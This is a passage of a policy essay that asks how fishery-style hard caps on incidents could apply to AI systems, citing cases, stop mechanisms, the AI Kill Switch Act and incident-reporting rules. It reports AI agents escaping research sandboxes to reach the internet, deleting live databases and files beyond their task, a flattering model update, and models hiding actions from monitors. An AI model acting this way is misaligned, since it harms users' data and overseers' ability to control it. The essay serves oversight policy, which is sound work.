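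One stop in July came closer to deployment because some OpenAI staff were already using the model. After it failed in new ways, OpenAI paused their access. Before restoring it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low-severity. Of all the stops, this one had the most concrete published test for restoring access. But replaying old failures reveals little about new kinds of failure, which were the reason for the pause.

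### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its research models. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails. The system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a particular program. The remaining delay arises because jobs briefly rely on a stored copy of their permission to run, and OpenAI is working to remove this delay.

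This makes an immediate closure physically possible in research, as satellite phones did for the Hawaiian fleet. But the 35 seconds start only after somebody has decided. On 20 September that decision took more than two hours, and a faster switch would have done little to shorten it.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a rule for stopping training jobs automatically. Training now takes place without an internet connection, 日本時事新聞 reports, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it pages the security team and stops the job. This is a hard cap of one incident, which suits an event that should never happen and that a machine can recognise. The rule would not transfer directly to a public service, because OpenAI lets its models use the internet after the research stage, so the same trigger would stop every job.

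In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run without it would stop by default, without anyone having to decide to stop it. The company called this an early guideline and admitted that it could not yet match the rigour of such documents in aviation or nuclear power.

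### The AI Kill Switch Act

In all the OpenAI cases, OpenAI itself decided on the stop, although it stood to lose from it. A bill in the US Congress would give the government the power to order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The published draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had written it before the public knew about the breach, although press coverage has presented the bill as a response to it.

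The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the model down. It applies to a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The power to order a stop would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would first have to find that at least one of these things had occurred outside structured testing:

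- somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

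*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower than this in that a covered incident must already have occurred, but broader in that three of the four findings require no harm. Read literally, the fourth finding could cover a commercial chatbot that pursues a trivial goal of its own. Any action must be proportionate to the incident, which is the safeguard against absurd orders.

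Under the bill, the secretary "may" order a stop after making a finding, so suspension is discretionary rather than automatic. The figure of ten deaths is a threshold for severity, and it is unclear whether ten deaths in separate incidents over a year would count as one covered incident. Anyone drafting a cap would need to settle that in the text.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't say when an order expires or what a company must show to have it lifted, which would leave a suspended company in much the same position as Cruise.

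The July breach would probably have fallen outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a test is no longer controlled once the model leaves that environment. The lawyer would have more trouble answering the second point, that OpenAI did not offer the model to customers.

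Bill Gates has objected to the whole idea. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The September incident gives him some support, since OpenAI was able to stop the run and had difficulty only in deciding to. But the incident also shows that monitoring is not an alternative to shutdown powers, as he treats it, because the run continued for more than two hours even though the monitoring worked. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raised a different criticism, that the government would depend on the companies to carry out its orders. The bill provides for audits and on-site inspections to check that they have.

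In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects are uncertain. The Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill from Republican John Kennedy in September, and Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, found little movement towards any federal standards.

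### What a count would have done

Suppose that each of these systems had operated under Hawaii's loggerhead cap of 17.

The cap would have made the greatest difference to Grok. Three million images in eleven days is about 190 a minute, so at a steady rate Grok would have reached 17 in under six seconds. If the cap had covered only images that appeared to show children, Grok would have reached it in about twelve minutes. It would have reached even a cap of 1,000 such images in less than half a day, whereas the first national block took twelve days. These figures optimistically assume that a filter recognised each image as Grok produced it. But when harm accumulates this fast, neither the exact cap nor a fairly poor filter changes the result much.

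A cap of 17 serious injuries would have left Cruise's cars running after the October crash, but a cap on lesser incidents might have stopped them earlier. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year in which driverless cars from Cruise or its rival Waymo got in the way of emergency crews. If the cap had counted such cases and 17 of them had involved Cruise, its cars would have been off the road before 2 October. The pedestrian would not have been dragged, although the suspension would have had nothing to do with the fault that caused the dragging. No count of incidents would have captured the Department of Motor Vehicles' other ground for suspending Cruise, which was that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

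A fixed limit on complaints would have worked badly for GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and any change to it annoys some of them, so a limit of 17 complaints would have reversed every update within minutes, including the good ones. Comparing the complaint rate with the previous version's would have been more useful, and might have brought the rollback forward by a day or two.

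OpenAI's research incidents are the closest thing to a real tally. 罗 reports that the company had found about 24 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-September, so a cap of 17 would have stopped the work before the incident of 20 September. But OpenAI was finding these cases by reviewing old records, and it expected to find more. In one case, an agent entered a system connected with Australia's public health insurance in June, and the company did not tell the Australian government until September. Such a count rises when someone searches, which may be months after the harm, so a company under such a cap could delay its own suspension by searching less carefully.

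A limit of one incident, the lowest possible, would have applied to both breaches. In July it could have taken effect only after someone noticed that the models had gotten out. In September OpenAI already had a plan to end the run automatically after a single event, but the plan failed when the company needed it.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | First known harm to stop | What stopped | How it resumed |
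|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | One serious injury, and footage the regulator said Cruise had withheld | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | 22 days | Driverless operation in California; Cruise then stopped it elsewhere | Supervised driving returned in 2024; driverless service never did |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users' reactions to a flattering update | OpenAI | 4 days | One version of the model | The previous version replaced it |
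| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of women and children | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | About 12 days to the first block | Access within each country | Governments lifted the blocks within about three weeks, after promises of safeguards |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Breach of its own and Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI | Response began a day after an internal service failed | Research models that could run code or reach the internet | Job by job, under tighter controls |
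| OpenAI, pause announced 18 August 2026 | The July breach, and Astra's possible hacking ability | OpenAI | Does not apply: partly a precaution | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | One agent reaching the internet | OpenAI | 2.5 hours for the run; up to 5 days for the wider pause | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | After repairs and further testing; the affected run did not restart |

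## Choosing which harms to count

In those imagined cases, the result depended more on what counted toward the cap than on the number 17. Few AI harms have all the features that make sea turtles unusually easy to count.

### What made turtles countable

A turtle interaction is a discrete event that happens on one line on one night, and an observer sees the result when the crew hauls the line in. Each cap covers a single species, so nobody has to compare harm to a loggerhead with harm to a leatherback. The cause is also clear, because the turtle comes up on the boat's own hook or tangled in its line.

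Every interaction also counts the same, partly by choice. NMFS could have given young turtles less weight, since many die before they can breed. In its 2020 rule, the agency explained that it instead assumed every hooked turtle was equally likely to reach its full reproductive potential. It had no reliable size at which to call a turtle an adult and did not know survival rates by age.

Finally, the total matters more than any single case. NMFS estimated that there were about 341,000 North Pacific loggerheads of all ages, so losing one makes no difference to the species, but steady losses to many fleets could harm it.

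Even when a harm meets all these conditions, someone has to choose to count it. The fishery also catches Guadalupe fur seals, a threatened species, but no hard cap covers them. According to the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, the 2019 biological opinion allowed for 11 seals a year and expected nine of them to die, while it allowed for 21 leatherbacks and expected three to die.

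The table compares four AI harms with the turtles.

| Condition | Agent deletes a user's data | Driverless-car collision | Psychological harm from a chatbot | Help with a mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete event | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One kind of harm | Yes | Injury and damage need separate counts | No | No |
| Clear link to the system | Usually, from logs | Yes, but fault may lie elsewhere | Rarely in a single case | Often disputed |
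| Similar severity | Within broad classes | No | No | No |
| Total matters more than one case | Yes | For minor collisions | Yes | No |

### An agent that deletes data

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using software tools, sometimes destroy files that nobody asked them to touch. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The same command wiped the backups, and the company had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Such an event has an exact time, and logs normally record which program issued the command.

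The rule still has to define what counts as one incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). That could count as one incident or 48,000. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats a harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, which includes any later lawsuits or fines. This suggests counting each run in which an agent destroys data as one incident.

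The study's rule for doubtful cases suits a cap less well. When it is unclear whether two reports describe the same incident, the rule keeps them separate, because wrongly merging them would erase an incident, while failing to merge them would only leave a duplicate. Under a cap of 17, each duplicate would use up about 6% of the year's allowance. Duplicates are also common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate records of AI agent failures and found that 115 repeated others. A cap needs someone to settle doubtful cases quickly, and each doubtful report should count provisionally until they do.

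AI incidents vary more in severity than incidents with turtles do, since an agent may delete a student's essay or a hospital's records. Separate counts for live business systems and personal files would address most of this variation, much as Hawaii had separate caps for two turtle species.

### A driverless-car collision

Collisions are discrete and leave physical evidence, but they range from a scraped bumper to a death. A single cap on all collisions would be a poor rule because it would treat 17 minor scrapes the same as 17 deaths. A drafter could set one cap for collisions that injure someone and a higher one for the rest.

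Whether the count should depend on fault is a harder question. The Hawaiian cap ignores fault, so an interaction counts the same whether the captain followed every rule or was careless. That is reasonable for turtles because the fleet's own gear causes every interaction. But a driverless car may be waiting at a red light when somebody drives into the back of it, so counting every collision would partly measure how well other people drive.

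Assessing fault in each case would take too long. After the Cruise crash, 11 days passed before the regulator had the full recording. It would be better to exclude a few situations that the car's own data can establish, such as another vehicle hitting the car while it was stationary, and to count everything else. The count would still include some blameless collisions, but the cap can be set higher to allow for them. The exclusions should be narrow, because a human driver started the Cruise crash, and excluding every collision begun by a human would have left out the worst case on record for that company.

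### Psychological harm from long use of a chatbot

Someone who talks to a chatbot for months may become dependent on it or sink deeper into a delusion, even if no single message is harmful. The harm may not have begun on any particular day, and it is hard to tell what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, met this problem when they tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. That is a different decision from suspending a system, but a cap would run into many of the same difficulties. The team wrote eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

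1. whether AI helped to cause the incident;
2. whether it falls in an excluded field, such as military use;
3. whether it belongs to a short list of events that always need a response;
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
5. how severe the harm was;
6. whether containing it requires several countries to cooperate;
7. whether it did irreversible harm across borders;
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider danger.

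The researchers then worked through ten documented cases, as in a tabletop exercise. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed. Under the criteria, five cases called for escalation, two called for an alert, and three were discarded. The method worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code.

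It worked less well for harms that build up. For these, the team found two faults in existing rules, including the EU AI Act and SB 53. One is that they apply to incidents one at a time. A single sexualised image may be only moderately severe, but millions are a disaster. This case met the team's own criteria only because the team grouped images with a common cause. EU rules for financial firms already require such grouping for computer failures.

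The other fault is that the rules treat continuing harms as discrete events. Gomez and colleagues use the term *standing conditions* for low-level harms that continue across a large population with no clear start or end. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. Counting each of those people as an incident would permanently exceed any plausible cap, but counting none of them would ignore the harm.

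A hard cap largely avoids the mistake of judging incidents one at a time, because it adds up events that each look tolerable. It does not address ongoing conditions that produce no separate incidents to count.

The study is more convincing about these gaps than about how well its own criteria work, because anyone can check the gaps against the laws. The people who designed the criteria also applied them, and had no independent answer to compare with theirs. They report that the deepfake and chatbot cases met the severity threshold once grouped, although neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. Those two results seem to have rested on judgement.

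For harms that are ongoing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*. Banks expect some fraud every month and act when losses rise above a set tolerance. AI companies would similarly agree on categories of psychological harm, measure them continuously, and report when a measure spikes above its baseline, rises for a sustained period or crosses a fixed threshold. A breach would be a discrete event even though the harm is not, so it could automatically trigger a rollback.

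This is probably the best available approach, but it has problems. OpenAI's figure covers distressed people who use ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT made them ill, so it could rise simply because more distressed people turn to chatbots. Comparing users of two versions of a model over the same weeks would remove much of that uncertainty. A baseline also treats whatever harm exists when measurement begins as normal, and a slow enough increase may never look abnormal. The paper itself warns that without agreed definitions, each developer will in effect set its own baseline.

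### Help with a mass-casualty attack

A cap of 17 makes no sense for attacks that kill thousands of people. A cap of one is little better, because it takes effect only after the first attack. Several years without an attack are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack were 5% a year, there would be a 77% chance of five years without one. The trigger therefore has to be something that happens before an attack.

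The incident counted could be a precursor to harm. The third criterion in the stress test covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control by the developer. Any of these requires a response even if nobody has been harmed yet. Countries must likewise notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. By contrast, SB 53 covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. This is a serious weakness, because a developer may see its model give dangerous help but cannot see what the recipient does next.

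Ortega (2025) offers a more general definition in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a model, the company would write a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident. Suppose the company had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack the power grid. If it then found someone using the model to coach them through such an attack, it would have to report this even if the attack failed. Nuclear regulation works similarly. In 2024 an American operator notified the regulator that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming.

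This definition is attractive because staff compare an event with a written claim instead of guessing whether the event could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Ortega concedes that companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that a government body review the claims before release. The proposal doesn't say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. This matters more for a suspension than for a duty to report, which is what Ortega had in mind. Almost any surprise weakens some claim slightly, so an automatic stop should require an event that shows a claim to be false.

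A precursor rule should also not require proof that AI contributed to a plot. One of the ten stress-test cases was an alleged plan to use the poison ricin in India. It failed the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. Excluding it may well have been right, but causation comes first in the sequence, so a case where causation is doubtful never reaches the near-miss criterion at the end. A suspension rule can avoid this by depending on what the model produced, regardless of what the recipient did with it. The company can check the model's output in its logs.

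For some dangers, even a precursor comes too late, so the trigger has to be a measured capability, as in an if-then commitment. Testers might compare novices who use the model with novices who don't, and the company would withhold the model if it improved their performance too much.

### Counting harm or counting contact

The Hawaiian cap counts every turtle that comes into contact with the gear, whether or not it is injured or dies. This follows the Endangered Species Act, whose definition of "take" includes capturing an animal as well as killing it. The Council reports an estimate that 16% of hooked loggerheads die, so counting contacts records about six times as many incidents as counting deaths would. But it also means the fishery can close after doing little damage, as it did in March 2019.

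This exchange is reasonable only if the ratio of contact to harm is known and fairly steady, as it roughly is for loggerheads. Golden (2011), in *Application of the Ryder et al. (2006) memo in assessing post-release mortality*, used observers' records of how each of 45 loggerheads was hooked between 2004 and 2008, and what gear remained, to estimate its probability of dying. The probabilities added up to 9.21 deaths, or about 20% of the turtles, which is within the later estimate's range of 11% to 22%. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and Sidhu and colleagues note that no system for recording AI near misses has been widely adopted yet.

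Data deletion still shows why contact is often the better thing to count. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, later restored the lost data, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported. In November 2026, while helping the law professor William Baude renumber pages, Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept old versions out of Claude's reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). A count of permanent losses would exclude both cases, although the agents behaved just as dangerously as if the files had been gone for good. It would also depend on how well customers had backed up their work. A drafter could instead count any unauthorised deletion of live data, whether or not anyone later restores it.

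Such a rule would sometimes suspend an agent over files that took a minute to recover. Better safeguards against permanent loss would not lower its count of incidents. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which should reduce permanent losses but not the number of unauthorised deletions. Hawaii's cap has the same flaw, since a crew that carefully removes every hook uses up as much of the allowance as one that cuts the line. Giving recoverable deletions their own, higher limit would reduce the problem.

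Hawaii's observers count only turtles on the line, and a cap on AI incidents should likewise exclude contact that was merely possible. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, 285 of the 487 records are disclosed security flaws or attacks demonstrated by researchers, and only five of those involved real harm. A single research website was the main source for 75 of the 336 records in their central analysis. A cap that included demonstrations would largely measure how closely researchers had examined a system, and it would penalise companies that invite their scrutiny.

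### When several parties contribute

At least four parties played a part in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's model generated the command, and Cursor's software let it run. Railway's system allowed one command to also destroy the backups. As Jacobs pointed out in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS had let the agent work on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment.

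A cap doesn't require dividing the blame, which would take months. The rule can depend only on whether the AI system took the harmful action without a person choosing it at that moment. Kumar and colleagues use a similar test to separate cases in which an agent acted from those in which a person acted on its output, but they marked 113 of their records, nearly a quarter, as debatable on this point. At that rate, about four incidents in a count of 17 would be open to dispute, enough to determine whether a system stays online.

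An incident can also count against more than one product. The PocketOS deletion could count toward separate limits for Cursor and the model. Counting it twice is fair because the two tallies help identify different causes. If deletions are concentrated in one application, that application probably gives its agents too much access, but if they occur at similar rates in many applications built on the same model, the model is the more likely cause. A model that serves thousands of applications would need a much higher limit than any one of them.

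Deliberate misuse should count in some cases. Leaving it out would exclude Grok, whose users asked for the images, and Grok is the clearest case for a cap so far. It would also exclude about half the registry records in which someone suffered a real consequence. Of those 184 records, 92 involved attacks in the wild and 87 were failures with no attacker. The registry is a selection of public reports, so these proportions may not hold for AI use in general.

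The main argument against counting misuse is that people could cause incidents deliberately to get a system suspended. To close the Hawaiian fishery on purpose, someone would have needed a permit and a boat, and would have had to catch several turtles in front of an observer. Anyone with an account might be able to get 17 forbidden answers from a chatbot in an afternoon. Counting misuse only when it harms someone other than the user would prevent the easiest kind of sabotage, but it wouldn't stop a saboteur willing to hurt people.

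Another condition for counting a harm is that the system did something its safeguards should have prevented. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of a letter, the victim still suffers a loss, but suspending the chatbot would make little sense because it did what it does for millions of honest users. Companies should not be the only ones to decide what their safeguards should prevent, because then the easiest way to stay under the cap would be to promise weaker safeguards.

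## Getting a complete count

People could believe Hawaii's turtle count because it came from observers on every trip rather than the crews. NOAA Fisheries treats the running total as provisional until it finalises its records after the season, but the count never depends on reports from anyone who profits from the catch.

The fishery had nothing like this in the 1990s. *Evaluation of Time-area Closures to Reduce Incidental Sea Turtle Take* (Kobayashi and Polovina, 2005) reports that observers were aboard for between 3.6% and 5.5% of longline sets each year from 1994 to 1999. For the rest, NMFS had captains' logbooks. The memorandum repeats an earlier estimate that logbooks recorded only about 9% of the turtles the fleet caught. At that rate, a cap of 17 turtles based on logbooks would have closed the fishery only after it had caught about 190.

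The 9% figure is rough because it dates from 1993, the year before the observer programme began. But McCracken had both observer and logbook records for 1994 to 1999, and *Estimation of Sea Turtle Take and Mortality in the Hawaiian Longline Fisheries* (2000) also treats the logbook entries for turtles as unreliable.

NMFS therefore estimated the totals from the few trips that observers had joined. The observers saw ten green turtles in those six years, and the agency's estimates for the whole fleet add up to about 240. A regulator can use such an estimate to inform policy but not to enforce a hard cap, because at 5% coverage each turtle an observer sees stands for about 20, more than Hawaii's whole annual allowance. The estimate would also have come too late, since NMFS had no complete list of trips until the year was over.

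Observer coverage was slow to improve. Environment Hawaiʻi's *Long-Lined, Short-Sighted* quotes an NMFS report of August 1996 that recommended observers on at least 20% of trips. NMFS later recorded that coverage stayed near 5% until a federal court ordered the increase in June 2000, and it reached 23% of sets in 2001. Observers joined every swordfish trip only when the fishery reopened in 2004 with the caps in place.

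### A cap without enough observers

California's drift gillnet fishery is an example of a hard cap proposed without that coverage. Its boats catch swordfish in large nets that hang in the water and also entangle whales, dolphins and turtles. In 2015 the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which advises the government on west coast fisheries, recommended strict limits. The fishery would close for up to two years if the fleet killed or seriously hurt two endangered whales or sea turtles within two years, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. A combined total of four short-finned pilot whales and bottlenose dolphins would also close it.

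NMFS aimed to have observers on 30% of sets. Observers covered 10.8% in the 2015–16 season and 22.4% in the next, according to *Swordfish Management Project Planning*, a letter from the conservation group Oceana (Enticknap and Shester, 2017). Four to six boats, or 18% to 27% of the fleet, never carried an observer, because they were exempt as unobservable.

If the fleet had killed two whales in unrelated sets and the count had relied on observers alone, the chance that observers saw both would have been about 5% at the higher level of coverage and about 1% at the lower. The exempt boats make this worse, because bycatch can be concentrated in a few vessels. Gilman, Kobayashi and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing sea turtle interactions in the Hawaii-based longline swordfish fishery*, found that one boat out of 68 had caught 23 of the 264 turtles on record, at 3.8 times the fleet's average rate.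 If a boat like that never carries an observer, the count is badly wrong and no one can tell from the data.

The Council understood this and had asked for full monitoring by 2018 and an end to the exemption, but it got neither. NMFS declined to make the boats pay for observers and offered a workshop on electronic monitoring instead. In June 2017, NMFS also withdrew the caps, calling them "not warranted at this time" in *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Highly Migratory Fisheries; California Drift Gillnet Fishery*. Its analysis had concluded that the costs far outweighed the benefits.

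A federal judge ruled the withdrawal illegal, and in April 2019 the government dropped its appeal, according to Saving Seafood (2019). NMFS adopted caps in 2020, but another court struck them down the following year. In 2022 Congress voted to phase out the nets.

NMFS had already used a better method in an emergency rule that was in force for part of 2013. The fishery would close for the season if an observer saw one sperm whale killed or seriously injured, and every boat had to carry an observer when it fished in water deeper than 1,100 fathoms, or about 2,000 metres. Boats without observers could still fish in shallower water. An AI rule could similarly allow a system to run unmonitored for low-risk work and require complete records wherever the counted harm can occur.

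### Who sees an AI incident

An observer in the Hawaii fishery sees the gear and the turtle at the same moment, but with AI, different people see the system's action and the harm it does.

The developer sees the most when the model runs on its own servers. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring, in which fast automated filters check the model's inputs and outputs, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews search stored logs for problems that both missed. But the developer usually can't see what happens after the output leaves its servers. For example, it may know that an agent issued a command to delete files but not whether the files mattered.

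Automated monitoring also misses many incidents in the systems it covers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were failures of the service itself, which should be among the easier problems to detect automatically. Monitors probably miss a larger share of harms that leave no error message, such as bad medical advice in a polite conversation. More sensitive filters would catch more of these, but would also produce more false alarms for staff to sort through.

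Privacy limits the logs further. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none of their data. Where it does store conversations, removing names protects people only partly, because researchers have shown that people can often still be identified. Requiring developers to keep everything would improve the count but also create a large store of intimate material that could be stolen.

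The business that deploys a model sees the consequences more clearly. PocketOS knew within minutes that its database was gone. But a deployer sees only its own incidents, so it can't tell whether a failure is isolated or the tenth this month, and it may want to keep the failure from its customers.

Users and bystanders are sometimes the only people who know about a harm, particularly when it builds up slowly. But many of them don't know that an AI system was involved. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm, for example, sees only a rejection letter. Even users who know the product's name rarely know which version of the model was running at the time.

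*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) explains that the two main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, depend on members of the public to submit news stories. The collections are useful for learning what can go wrong, but journalists hear about the cases that make good stories, so dull incidents and incidents that companies settle quietly are rarely included.

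Nobody holds the logs for models that people download and run on their own machines. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deepfake tools, which users had copied thousands of times before any regulator took an interest. Even a perfect count of the harm would be of little use here because no company could switch off the copies, so a hard cap is realistic only for hosted models.

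### What companies must report now

Several laws already oblige companies to report some AI incidents. The table gives the main ones in Europe and the United States.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority |
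| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, an appropriate authority |
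| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| US federal crash reporting | Certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Sooner for serious crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
| California vehicle rules | Collisions of self-driving cars on test | 10 days | Department of Motor Vehicles |

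None of these rules ties a number of reports to a suspension. A tenth report has no more automatic effect than a first.

Some of the duties are very new. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set Article 73 to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone planning to rely on Article 73 reports should check the current timetable. The code of practice is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign the code. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version applied only to much larger disasters, with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, before New York adopted California's definition.

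Both vehicle rules are older than these, and California's came first. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that since 2021 the federal rule has covered both driverless cars and cars whose driver must stay alert.

A drafter could not just add up these reports and cap the total, because the AI rules outside transport mostly cover disasters, and the total for most kinds of harm would be close to zero. The PocketOS deletion would not have qualified under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and it fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which Gomez and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It would not have fallen under Article 73 either, since a coding tool is not normally a high-risk system under the Act.

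The deadlines are also too long for some harms. Grok's surge of sexualised images was largely over in eleven days, so with fifteen days allowed for each report, the count would have reached the cap after most of the damage was done. Fifteen days is reasonable for a written explanation, but for a cap, a company should first send a bare notice at once, as Hawaii's observers do by satellite phone.

### Counting from press reports

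Using a count that already exists would be much easier. Anyone can download the AI Incident Database, and a rule that counted its entries would need no cooperation from the companies. Abraham and colleagues tested how well this would work in a study for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them, Sean McGregor, comes from the organisation that edits the database, so they had no reason to make it look bad.

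They used self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and penalizes those that don't. This gave them an official monthly series to compare with the database's entries on autonomous vehicles. They used the same rules to sort each month in both series into one of six phases, based on how high the number of incidents was and whether it was rising. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". If press reports were a good substitute for official ones, each month should usually have fallen into the same phase in both series.

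They did so in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Chance agreement was 9.7%, because each series used some phases far more often than others. Kappa was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, which means the phase in press reports was almost no help in predicting the phase in the official record.

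The raw counts did not match any better. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between them was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for slow reporting raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The comparison is somewhat harsher than necessary. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the official series never entered, so the two could not agree. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, against about eight expected by chance, which is better but still poor. The study is also a little careless about its period, since the dates it gives for the overlap, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74 months, not 85.

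A more important reservation is that the two series measure different things. The official one includes minor scrapes in California. The database includes incidents from outside the state and some involving Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be in charge, but it has few scrapes, because newspapers don't report them. The result is therefore strong evidence against using press reports to count common, minor incidents, but much weaker evidence against using them to count rare and terrible ones, since press coverage might track deaths quite well.

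Delay is a problem for either kind. The average gap between an autonomous-vehicle incident and its report was 170 days. A few very late reports probably raise that average, but even if only a modest number are late, those incidents would count toward the wrong year under an annual cap.

Counting incidents from press coverage would also treat companies unfairly. A famous company would reach its cap sooner than an obscure one with the same record, and the obscure one could stay under its cap longer by keeping journalists away. The 75 vehicle incidents in the study generated 565 reports, so a rule carelessly drafted to count reports instead of incidents would mostly measure press interest.

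Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts, not a formula, interpret the database. They show that a reader who knows the industry can pick out events such as Cruise's arrival in California and its exit. This is sensible for monitoring trends, although the readers in the test were the researchers themselves, who already knew what had happened. Expert interpretation doesn't help with a hard cap, because letting an expert decide what the number means restores the discretion that the cap was supposed to remove.

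### When a report can close the business

The weakness of official reports is that they come from the company. The ICML study used California's collision record as its ground truth, but that record is more like a captain's logbook than an observer's notes. A collision leaves a damaged car and often a witness, so the record is probably more complete than the turtle logbooks were, but many AI incidents leave neither physical damage nor a witness.

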